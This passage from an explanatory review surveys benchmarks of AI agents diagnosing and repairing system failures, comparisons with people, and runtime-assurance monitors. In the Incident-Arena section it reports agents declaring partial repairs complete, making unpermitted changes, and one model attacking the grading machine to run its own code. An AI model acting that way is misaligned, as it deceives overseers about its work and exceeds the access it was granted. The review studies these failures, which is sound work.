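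A perfect score on 17 faults does not rule out a substantial failure rate, because an agent that handled nine such faults in ten would get all 17 right about one time in six. What the score shows about novel failures also depends on which faults are in the set. An experiment by members of the SREGym team suggests that most of the 21 faults in an earlier version were of recognisable types. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnosis program built around Jev, a model that can only choose from a list of possible answers. Ordinary code collected the evidence and supplied the list. Of the program's 105 diagnoses, 80 passed, and the median time was 14.6 seconds.

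In five attempts at each of the 21 faults, the program passed every time on 16 and failed every time on the other five. Like a fault classifier, it can't name a kind of fault that its designers left out. Because it still diagnosed about three-quarters of the test set, a high score on that set is weak evidence that a system can diagnose unfamiliar faults. A system's results on the five faults that the program never got right would be more informative.

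Rachleff and colleagues say that the benchmark scores show what models can do in contained systems, whereas a real investigation may involve old, convoluted software and enormous amounts of data. SREGym's largest application has 40 microservices, while big internet companies commonly run thousands. At AngelList, one of Cognition's customers, Devin handled half of all incidents from start to finish on its own, and engineers were involved in the other half.

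### General agents and hand-built procedures

Before 2026, many developers tried to make up for weak models by prescribing the steps of the investigation. Their programs specified which data the model read and in what order, or divided the work among several specialised agents. The drawback for novel failures is that whoever writes the procedure has to anticipate where the evidence will be.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five published agents of this kind with three simpler arrangements on 90 recorded failures from eight public collections. The simplest arrangement gave the model one package of evidence and asked for an answer, another let the model write its own database queries, and the third was the general coding agent Codex. Each method ranked the components most likely to be the cause, and the researchers counted how often its first choice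 was right.

Averaged over three mid-priced models, the simple arrangements were right in 65–77% of cases and the hand-built agents in 16–53%. Even the single call with an evidence package beat the best hand-built agent by 12 percentage points. Statistical methods without a language model were right in 6–39% of cases, and random guessing would have been right in 5.5%.

An agent that follows a prescribed procedure can miss the source of a failure. In one case, a shopping-cart program could no longer reach the program that tracks stock. The shopping-cart program's log contained 43 refused connections to the stock program in the period before the incident and 609 during it, while messages about successful stock queries fell from 3,205 to none. A model that received this log in its evidence package correctly identified the stock program as the source. FoA, one of the hand-built agents, can choose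 only among the steps of its built-in procedures, so it doesn't read the log when the procedure it selects has no step for doing so.

SREGym provides similar evidence. Claude Code and Stratus both used Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Code left more of the investigation to the model. It did better than Stratus on the new problems, both without noise (28% against 18%) and with it (49% against 10%). Rachleff and colleagues also report that their industry's long instructions and specialised designs became a hindrance as models improved, but they sell a general agent and so have an interest in that conclusion.

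Investigating for longer does not necessarily make a diagnosis more accurate. In experiments by Bi and colleagues, making a model reason harder changed its accuracy by at most a few percentage points, while taking up to seven times as long. On Hugging Face's *ITBench-AA*, a related benchmark built with IBM, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns on average and scored 30%, while the much cheaper Gemma 4 31B took 58 turns and scored 37%. Choosing a better model helped more. In Bi and colleagues' comparison, the simple arrangements were right in 60–71% of cases with two weaker models and in 74–87% with three stronger ones. GPT-6 Astra, one of the stronger three, had a perfect score on SREGym-Lite but still got more than a tenth of these cases wrong.

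These results are stronger evidence for using general agents on ordinary failures than on novel ones. Bi and colleagues excluded recordings with several simultaneous faults and those in which they found no evidence of the fault. This was reasonable, since nobody can fairly mark an answer that the data don't support, but the excluded cases probably included some of those most like novel failures. The methods also received a list of all the components and only had to name the faulty one. In the example of the coolant that attacks a seal, naming the seal would count as a complete success, even if the method didn't identify the coolant as the cause.

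### Whether a right answer rests on evidence

All nine of SREGym's marking questions compare the diagnosis with the injected fault. They do not assess whether the agent had good grounds for its diagnosis, so a lucky guess gets full marks. This would matter less if the test faults were a fair sample of real ones, but an agent that relies on knowing which faults are common will guess badly when the fault is new.

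The program that Su and colleagues built at least attaches its evidence to each diagnosis. In one problem, copies of a web server kept running out of memory. Their template allowed 256 MiB, but each copy was limited to 16 MiB because a rule in Kubernetes rewrote the limit whenever a copy started. The system had five sets of such rules. The program found the difference between template and copy, found one set that applied to this server, and named it as the cause. It was right in all five attempts.

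The evidence showed only that the limit had changed and that the rules applied to the server. The program inferred that the rules had changed the limit. An engineer could have tested this by switching the rules off and starting a new copy. The inference was safe enough here because only one set of rules fitted, but if two sets had applied to the server, the test would have been necessary.

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes the same weakness from experience in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026). Palcuie finds language models superhuman at reading logs and request records but still prone to confuse correlation with causation when they look for a root cause. This can easily happen when a new version of a program went live just before a failure. The new version is often to blame, so a model that always suspects it will often be right, whether or not it has checked.

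Agents can also have the right evidence and disregard it. In another SREGym problem, a program crashes because someone has changed a database's password and the program can't log in. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, even though they had seen that the program could reach the database over the network but could not open a session, which fits a wrong password much better. In one attempt, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still settled on memory. Clark and colleagues observe that once an agent has written down a cause, it interprets later evidence as support for it.

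Rachleff and colleagues report that agents in real operations still stop at the first plausible cause, and an engineer then has to tell them to investigate further. Their remedy is a second agent that checks the first agent's recent reasoning and tool results for errors such as ignoring contradictory data or mistaking a trigger for the underlying problem. Such a reviewer could have objected to the memory theory. It would have had less evidence to review in the disk problem, because no agent had collected any about the disk.

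Tests that let agents act on their hypotheses can encourage better habits. Clark and colleagues criticise Cloud-OpsBench, another 2026 benchmark, because it gives agents a frozen snapshot of a failed system. This makes comparisons fairer because every agent sees the same data, but agents can't change a setting and watch what happens, which is an important way to distinguish causation from correlation.

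A test can also include cases in which nothing is wrong. Every SREGym problem contains a fault, so the benchmark does not penalize an agent for always reporting one. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* lets agents read the full source code and live data, as an on-call engineer could. Some of its 1,079 tasks are control tasks with no injected fault, in which the correct answer is that there is no incident. Control tasks are important because most alarms in operation may be false, and an agent that blames a healthy program for a harmless disturbance and then repairs it can cause a failure.

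## Unfamiliar puzzles and hard medical cases: comparisons with people

Nobody gave the SREGym problems to engineers, so there are no human scores to compare with the agents' low scores on its new failures. The best direct comparisons between AI systems and people on unfamiliar problems come from puzzle games without instructions and from hard medical cases. In both, the strongest AI systems now do better than the people tested.

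### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to learn what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and then plan the moves. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

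The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes several steps the designers took to make the games unfamiliar. The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers considered two games too alike if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The foundation keeps 110 games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

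An AI system's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level at their first attempt, and a is the number the AI system took. If people needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, the formula would give 1%. But testers stop the system after 5h actions, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. Later levels carry more weight in the overall score. In March, the best model scored 0.5% overall, so it must have failed levels carrying at least seven-eighths of the total weight.

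By November, the picture had changed completely:

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |

The November scores on the standard setup appear in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the two OpenAI models reached those scores on an adapted setup.

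In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These are general features of OpenAI's service and contain no hints about the games. The adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. But the same model's scores differ by 37 points between the two setups, so a reliability figure applies to the model together with the software around it.

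The foundation treats game-specific software differently. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Those scores partly measure the ingenuity of the people who wrote the program.

The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. This figure does not measure a typical person's success rate. Designers reworked or dropped games that fewer people solved, so the selection favoured people. Even so, on the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

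This is good evidence of an ability to build explanations from experiments, which fault classifiers lack. In one run with programming tools, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added others for combat and for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. The General Diagnostic Engine made the same kind of check, but engineers had to supply its model of the machine.

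It is less clear how unfamiliar the games still were by November. Each private game was new to the models, but the format was public, and developers could have trained on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. Preparation can take a system a long way. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. Some of the progress since March may therefore reflect practice with this type of game, which would make the private games closer to new combinations of familiar rules than to a fault of unknown type.

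The games are also easier to work with than broken machinery. In the games, the same action in the same state always has the same result, players can see when they have solved a level, and they can start again after a mistake. In a broken machine, a sensor may be wrong, the fault may come and go, and an experiment may cause damage. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the robustness of the model's ability the key unknown and expects many problems with open-ended tasks, a prediction made within days of the model's release.

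### Hard medical cases

Medical diagnosis is closer to finding a fault in a machine, because the doctor reasons from symptoms to a hidden cause and must choose which tests to order. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, works through simulated cases in this way. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the earlier version of the experiment, in which a program called the Gatekeeper has the case record and answers requests from the AI system or the physician. In one case, a 63-year-old woman becomes breathless on exertion. Some of her test results come from the published case and the Gatekeeper makes up others, but neither the AI system nor the physician can see which are which.

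Such an evaluation is harder than naming the disease from a complete record, because a physician who never orders the right test will fail, as the SREGym agents did when they never checked the disk.

In the first results, published in June 2025, King and Nori (2025) report in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. This was more than four times the physicians' rate, which was therefore at most about 21%. The study used 304 cases and a panel of 21 American and British doctors, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The article raises the question of whether a system that can diagnose rare diseases ("zebras" in medical slang) would also recognise common ones ("horses").

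Microsoft's study in *Science* in October 2026 went some way towards an answer by adding more typical emergency cases. The physicians were generalists and could consult reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) gives the share of correct diagnoses:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, from the journal | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergencies | 80% | 47% |

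The AI system's lead shrank from 47 to 33 percentage points on the typical cases but remained large. On this evidence, MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated patients better than a generalist with reference works. However, a hospital would send many of the journal's cases to specialists, and a team of them would be much harder to outperform.

These cases are much more like rare diseases than new ones, because each needs a known diagnosis for the answers to be marked. A rare disease is in the textbooks, so diagnosing it is like recognising a known fault in a new place, or several known faults together. When doctors in Los Angeles saw a rare pneumonia in previously healthy young men in 1981, no textbook described AIDS. The useful response was to recognise that no known disease explained the cases and to investigate further. A test that gives credit only for naming an established disease cannot measure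 that ability.

Results on published cases are also in doubt because a model may have been trained on the answers. The researchers tested MAI-DxO on the case of the breathless woman on the day the journal published it, which avoids this problem, but one case is too few to estimate a success rate.

The simulated evidence may also be cleaner than evidence in practice. If every invented result fits the diagnosis, the AI system never has to detect a mislabelled blood sample or a faulty scanner. It could score 83% on simulated patients and still accept false readings, as the nuclear crews with stuck gauges did.

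### Right once and right every time

Accuracy is the average success rate over single attempts, so it doesn't measure consistency, which is success on every attempt at the same problem or close variants of it. If MAI-DxO had an 83% chance of success on every case, doctors could run it five times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 96% of the time. If it were always right on 83% of cases and always wrong on the rest, its average would be the same, but running it again would not help.

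When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of k successes in a row is

pᵏ

A system that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row only 61% of the time. To estimate consistency without assuming independence, researchers can ask the same question n times and count the correct answers, c. The chance that k of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is

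C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct answers out of six, the chance for four answers is 5/15, or 33%. The chance that at least one of the four is correct is 100%, so the same record can look perfect or poor depending on the measure.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries. On average, they got all 16 answers for a group right, four for each question, 86% of the time.

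| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Four versions, four tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra usually answers a given question either always correctly or always wrongly. It gets the same question right four times in a row 97.5% of the time, compared with the 91.5% expected if its errors were random. Getting the same answer repeatedly is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

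Changing the question slightly has a much larger effect. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any error had errors on only one of the four versions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. For that version, 78 of 108 answers were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three combined. Success on three similar problems therefore didn't reliably predict success on the fourth, and another company's model would often have made the same mistake. This suggests that tests of fault diagnosis should vary each fault slightly as well as repeat it, although Kelly and colleagues tested single answers, not long investigations.

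The results do not show that AI is less consistent than people. Four people tried the original version of each question once, without calculators or other tools, and were right 90.8% of the time. The best models did better, even though the researchers chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong and kept only those that at least three of the four people got right. Nobody measured whether people could get all 16 answers right. If their mistakes were random, they would do so only about 21% of the time.

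People and models fail on different things. People had most trouble with logic and arithmetic, while errors of visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. Extra reasoning barely helped with visual errors. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for full consistency by 42 points on mathematical questions, but by only 3 points on visual ones. A model may therefore be more dependable when it diagnoses a machine from text logs than when it reads dials through a camera.

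Consistency also matters when interpreting the time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, defines it as the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 on largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. It also finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

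A 27-hour horizon means that the model fails at half of the tasks of that length, so nobody can rely on it to complete one. If the results were independent, it would complete four in a row only about 6% of the time. The model is more reliable on shorter tasks, but how much more depends on how the risk of failure builds up during a task. If that risk were the same for every hour of work, the chance of completing a task of t hours would be 0.5 raised to the power t/27. The model would then succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about four hours, 99% on tasks of 23 minutes and 99.9% on tasks of just over two minutes.

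## From a correct diagnosis to a safe repair

MAI-DxO had to name each patient's disease, not treat it. A broken machine also has to be repaired, and a correct diagnosis doesn't always make clear how. The repair has to remove the fault, fix any damage the fault has already done, last through the next restart and leave everything else working.

These demands can conflict, for example when a database query runs slowly. *DBAgent*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, discusses two standard remedies. Giving each query more memory reduces the need for slow temporary files, but the machine may run short of memory when many queries run at once. Adding an index, which lets the database find rows without reading the whole table, speeds up the query but can slow down programs that often change the data. Even routine maintenance can hold up other users if an administrator does it at a busy time. An administrator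 who knows exactly why a query is slow can therefore still choose a repair that makes matters worse.

### The right fault and the wrong action

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between diagnosis and repair on 302 failures of a demonstration online shop. Language models read the logs, measurements and system state, named the faulty program and the type of fault, and chose an action. The researchers had listed the valid repairs for each failure in advance.

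The strongest models named the right program in 91.4–99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 36.8–60.3%. Even when they had identified both the program and the type of fault, 39.5–62.0% of their repairs were invalid. In one failure, the shopping-cart program could not look up the network addresses of other programs. Restarting it would not help because the fault was in the lookup. Similarly, fixing a bad rule for directing web traffic requires reversing the rule, not restarting the program that receives the traffic.

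The researchers also tried a fixed table that matched each type of fault to a standard action. Given perfect diagnoses, the table produced a valid repair 59.9% of the time, about as often as the best language model did after a correct diagnosis. So the name of the program and the type of fault are not enough to determine the repair, which also depends on details such as which rule to reverse or which limit to raise.

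These results probably understate what an agent could do on a live system, where it could try another action if the first failed. Some actions marked invalid might also have worked. Qi and colleagues carried out one model's 146 valid repairs on a running copy of the shop, and all of them restored service, but that doesn't show what its other 156 choices would have done.

### Twenty repairs on live systems

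*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could complete a repair. It set 20 tasks in three working applications: an office chat service, a business-management program and an online shop. An agent had an hour, could read measurements and logs, and could change only what the task permitted.

After the agent finished, ordinary programs ran two checks, and a trial passed only if it met both. The recovery check sent new traffic through the application for three minutes and compared its speed and error rate with those of a healthy copy. The safety check restarted the affected program or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair lasted. It also checked that the agent had stayed within its permissions and left protected data and safeguards intact. An agent could not pass by emptying a work queue or shutting out users. For every task, the researchers confirmed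 that a reference repair passed and that doing nothing failed.

Ten models made 3,000 attempts between them, at several levels of reasoning effort. The paper's headline figure for the best configuration is 64.3%, although its breakdown by task adds up to 60%. Averaged over all levels of effort, the results for some of the models were:

| Model | Passed | Chance of three passes in a row on a task |
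|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 18.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 9.6% |

GPT-6 Astra tended to pass or fail the same tasks repeatedly. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, it would have passed three times in a row only about 21% of the time. On one task with two faults, GPT-6 Astra passed all 15 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed none. On another with three faults, Opus 5.5 passed 13 of 15 and GPT-6 Astra passed none. Trying again with the same model would often be useless, but a different model might succeed.

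Twelve of the tasks combined two or three faults, the middle grade of novelty. In one, a fault in the database's permissions prevented users from deleting records, while a wrong setting in a queue stopped background jobs. Agents made the whole reference repair in 964 of 1,779 trials on these tasks, and 53% of those trials passed. In another 595 trials they made only part of the repair, and 2.5% passed, but the agent declared the work complete in 549 of the 595. Many agents seem to have found one real fault and assumed they had found them all, much as the SREGym agents stopped at a bad application setting and missed the resource limit behind it.

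The exact pass rates are uncertain because the test had only 20 tasks, 13 of them in the chat service. The researchers also didn't grade whether an agent could name the fault, because they found no dependable way to do so.

### Complete repairs that failed

Agents often found the right action quickly, with a median time of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with a usable record, but only 966 of those 1,638 trials (59%) passed.

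In 340 of the failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered. Sometimes the agent stopped while a queue was still draining or a program was still restarting. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicated records, that correcting the setting did not remove. Similarly, unblocking a coolant pipe does not repair a bearing that overheated while the pipe was blocked.

Another 329 trials failed a safety check, often because the agent spoiled a good repair. In 145 trials, it moved a recurring maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it corrected the limit on database connections, then raised it above the permitted maximum.

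What an agent did after completing the reference repair was closely related to its chance of passing:

| After completing the reference repair | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Made no further change | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made a further change | 931 | 53.0% |
| Finished within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| Finished after 2–10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Finished after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

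About half of these failures came from agents stopping before the service had recovered, so the answer is not simply to stop sooner. A long delay may be a symptom of an unsuccessful repair, because an agent that sees continuing trouble will keep working. Fu and colleagues checked whether hard tasks explained the pattern and found that, on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that finished within two minutes still did better than those that took at least five. The researchers recommend testing the repair under realistic traffic and otherwise leaving it alone.

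A single successful test is not enough to confirm a repair. In a separate experiment, an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that the fault was resolved because a test had succeeded just before the fault returned. Without the interfering process, agents repaired the same fault and reported it correctly in all 17 trials. An intermittent fault could mislead an agent or an engineer in the same way.

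Agents also made changes they had no permission to make in 448 of the 1,948 trials the paper classifies as failures. In 261 of the 439 cases with a detailed record, the agent changed a setting in a different part of the system from the fault. Such changes were the main reason for 31% of Grok 4.7's failures and 9% of GPT-6 Astra's; GPT-6 Astra more often ran out of time. In an earlier version of the test, whose instructions left out what the agent had to submit, Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine that graded its work and ran its own code there. Confusing instructions are common in real emergencies, so outside limits on an agent's access matter even when its intended task is harmless.

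More reasoning helped only a little. For the eight models with five levels of effort, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, a difference small enough to be chance, while the average cost per trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The pass rate rose by 9.7 percentage points on tasks with several faults and fell by 3.1 points on tasks with one, but these estimates are even less certain. However much an agent reasons, it has to check the queue again to know whether it has drained.

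### Database administrators and their automated rivals

Nobody gave the *Incident-Arena* tasks to people, but human database administrators have taken a similar test, *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It has 106 failure scenarios in live PostgreSQL databases, which programs were using during the repair. A repair counted as safe only if it restored the database or removed the fault without breaking the scenario's safety rules.

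The administrators repaired 93.4% of scenarios safely, which corresponds to 99 of the 106. The best automated system managed 17.9%, or 19. Six of the eight automated systems were built directly on general language models, and the other two were specialised database agents using GPT-5.5. Across all 848 automated runs, the success rate fell at each stage:

| Stage | Automated runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
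| Correct diagnosis | 32.7% |
| Recovery | 19.6% |
| Safe recovery | 12.4% |

More than a third of the recoveries were therefore unsafe. The safe success rate was 19.6% on easy scenarios and 7.6% on hard ones.

This is the clearest evidence that people have been much better than AI systems at making safe repairs, but the human standard is poorly defined. The paper's abstract has only the label "Human DBA reference", with no details of how many administrators took part, how experienced they were or whether they worked together. The test also had reference solutions, so it measured skill with faults its designers understood.

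The best automated result was far below the 64% in *Incident-Arena*, probably for several reasons. *Incident-Arena* is newer and included stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37% of its trials and GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, which suggests that a database agent using GPT-5.5 would also have done worse than the leaders there. Diagnosis was a bigger obstacle in *DBA-Bench*, where agents had to search thousands of measurements and could choose among several remedies with different drawbacks. They diagnosed the fault in only a third of runs. In *Incident-Arena*, agents carried out the whole reference repair more than half the time, perhaps partly because their limited controls left fewer actions to consider.

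Database repair is still difficult for newer models. *DIAGDBENCH* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 454 database problems. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24 out of 100, and most of the others scored below 45. The score combines the database's performance after the repair with a language model's marks for the written diagnosis, including its evidence and the safety of its advice. It is not a percentage of safe repairs, so it cannot be compared directly with the administrators' 93.4%. The researchers also selected problems that had been hard for a reference agent.

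Some of these problems came from records of real incidents, and others from administrators' manuals. Zhao and colleagues drew 17 basic causes from the manuals and catalogued all 833 possible single causes, pairs and triples. Causes can interact. For example, a missing index makes an update examine more rows, so the update holds its locks for longer and blocks other users. If an administrator only removed the lock, the blockage would return with the next update.

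A direct comparison between current models and people would require administrators to take one of the newer tests, or GPT-6 Astra to take *DBA-Bench*. The human lead of 75 percentage points applies only to the systems tested in mid-2026. More recent results suggest the lead has shrunk, but they don't show by how much.

### When faults overlap

Most repair tests start with a healthy system, add one problem and stop when the agent has dealt with it. An engineer on duty may face several problems at once, any of which can hide another. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore injected about 60 faults over an hour in each run. About six were active at any time, and each lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the test removed it. Some arrived as software updates that had passed the usual automatic tests.

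Every two minutes, the agent received the full list of alerts and had up to 110 seconds to act. Ignoring a penalty for attempting forbidden actions, the score was

100 × (faults noticed + faults located + faults repaired) / (3 × all faults)

with a fault counted as located only if the agent had also noticed it, and as repaired only if the agent had done both. An agent that noticed and located every fault but repaired none would score 66.7.

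A program that used fixed rules to group the alerts and a language model to choose repairs scored highest, at 41.3. A script with no AI, which responded to each kind of alert with a standard action such as a restart, came second with 33.5. The script repaired 2.4% of the faults while they were active, and no other method repaired more.

Intervening could also make the service worse. When the script intervened, users experienced 11% more disruption than when nobody acted. One language-model method increased disruption by 50%, while another reduced it by 23% but repaired no faults in time. That reduction could come from temporary relief or from chance differences between runs, so measuring disruption reliably would require more runs.

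Speed mattered when a software update had the wrong tag and the previous version had to be restored. In one run, the best-scoring program did this three minutes after the fault appeared, and the service recovered. In another, Claude Code identified the affected program but first tried two settings changes that didn't help and a patch that the test's rules rejected. It restored the previous version only two minutes before the fault was due to disappear, too late for the repair to take effect.

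Tian and colleagues designed the schedule as a stress test, with far more faults than a typical hour of operation. They used two low-cost models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and no human team faced the same stream of faults. The results are therefore poor evidence of how well the best agents perform or how agents compare with people. One of the tested agents completely handled 16.7% of faults when a run contained five, 6.7% when it contained ten, and none in the full test. Those runs also differed in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with overlapping faults making repair harder.

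### Repairing software in orbit

Operators can send a correction to a satellite only while a ground station is in view. Satellites in the same group may also run different versions of the same program, so a correction that works in one version can be wrong for another.

*SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 16 to 64 satellites using software components from F Prime, NASA's open-source flight software. Language-model agents on the ground decided whether to change the code, restart a program or restore its settings. Each code change had to pass tests on the ground before it went to a satellite, and every repaired program then had to pass another check in simulated orbit.

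Within ten minutes, SatMend restored 192 of 224 faulty programs. The best rival repair agent restored 124, and a table of fixed recovery rules restored 36. None of the repairs broke a healthy program. In one run, the satellite that relayed messages to the others had also failed. SatMend restored this relay after 28 seconds and all 16 faulty programs after 79 seconds, before the first contact ended at 90 seconds. One rival restored the relay almost as quickly but took 246 seconds to finish, because its code corrections were not ready until the second contact.

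The 224 programs were copies from a smaller set of programs, which had faults in three families of code, plus one temporary error and one wrong setting. The designers knew about all the faults and supplied descriptions of what each component should do. In the hardest test, with 64 satellites and a broken relay, SatMend restored only half of the faulty programs. The experiment is good evidence that agents can prepare and deliver repairs under tight time limits, but weak evidence about faults of unknown type.

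A satellite also needs some part that the repair cannot break. In these simulations, a separate program on each satellite installed the updates and was never faulty. If that installer were faulty on a real satellite, operators on the ground could have a correct repair but no way to apply it.

### Repair agents in production

Companies now sell or use agents for such work, but much of the published evidence comes from the companies themselves. Huawei has connected DBAgent, which diagnoses problems and recommends remedies, to the service that monitors its cloud data warehouse. In a test by Chen and colleagues, some of them Huawei employees, DBAgent beat the strongest competing method by 23% and made few unsupported claims. The test used frozen records of real incidents and usually compared the recommended remedy with the one in the record. This comparison can't show whether a remedy would have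 lasted through a restart or disrupted other work.

EDB (2026), which sells PostgreSQL software, tested its own product on a slow query caused by a missing index. The product can recommend a repair or apply it within limits set by the customer. A missing index is, as EDB notes, one of the most common database faults, so even a perfect result would be almost no evidence of how the product handles novel failures.

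Specialised systems are also difficult because a general model may never have seen their documentation. *GaussMaster* (2025) describes an agent for GaussDB, a database that banks use and whose inner workings are not public. On 1,614 real questions from banks, general models often gave no clear answer or assumed that GaussDB worked like PostgreSQL. According to the paper, they may also invent commands or carry out risky operations. An ordinary fault in such a system can be as unfamiliar to the model as a new kind of fault in a well-documented one.

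Another vendor claim is Cognition's report that Devin handled half of all incidents on its own at AngelList, a customer. To calculate a rate of safe repair from that figure, we would need to know how many of the repairs engineers later reversed and how many of the failures came back. If Devin mostly handled familiar incidents and engineers handled the rest, its record would be little evidence of how well it could handle a failure that was new to everyone.

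## Monitors, simple backups and calls for help

When an agent fails to repair a website, engineers can take over while customers wait. A car or an aircraft may have only a few seconds, so its designers must prepare a fallback in advance and decide what will trigger it. The dominant approach is runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control from a component that nobody can fully verify to a simpler one that engineers have checked thoroughly.

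### Switching while the backup can still cope

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not that the pilot was unconscious.

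Engineers call the general design the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper and the motto "using simplicity to control complexity" to a 2001 paper. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, normally runs the machine. A monitor watches it, and a backup controller is ready if needed. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that if the backup is simpler than the primary controller, engineers have to trust only the backup and the switch that lets it take over.

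The monitor must switch while the backup can still keep the machine safe, which may be well before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. If a car can brake at b metres per second squared and is d metres from the wall, its speed v is safe only if

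v² ≤ 2bd

The monitor therefore compares v² with 2bd, with some allowance for delay, and brakes before the two become equal.

This reasoning does not depend on how the primary controller works. The monitor responds in the same way to any command that would bring the car too close to the wall, including one caused by a neural network mistake that nobody imagined. Engineers can even replace the network without verifying the monitor and backup again. For novel failures inside the primary controller, the monitor has a big advantage over an OOD detector because it only has to detect that the car is running out of room, not that anything is unfamiliar.

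The backup also needs somewhere safe to take the machine. A car can stop, but an ordinary aeroplane cannot, so its backup might fly in a circle clear of mountains. A spacecraft might move to an orbit that avoids its neighbours. Verifying the backup can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. With those checks, even neural networks that sometimes issued unsafe commands could provably keep groups of F-16s from colliding. The proof, like the others, applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft.

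### The aviation standard

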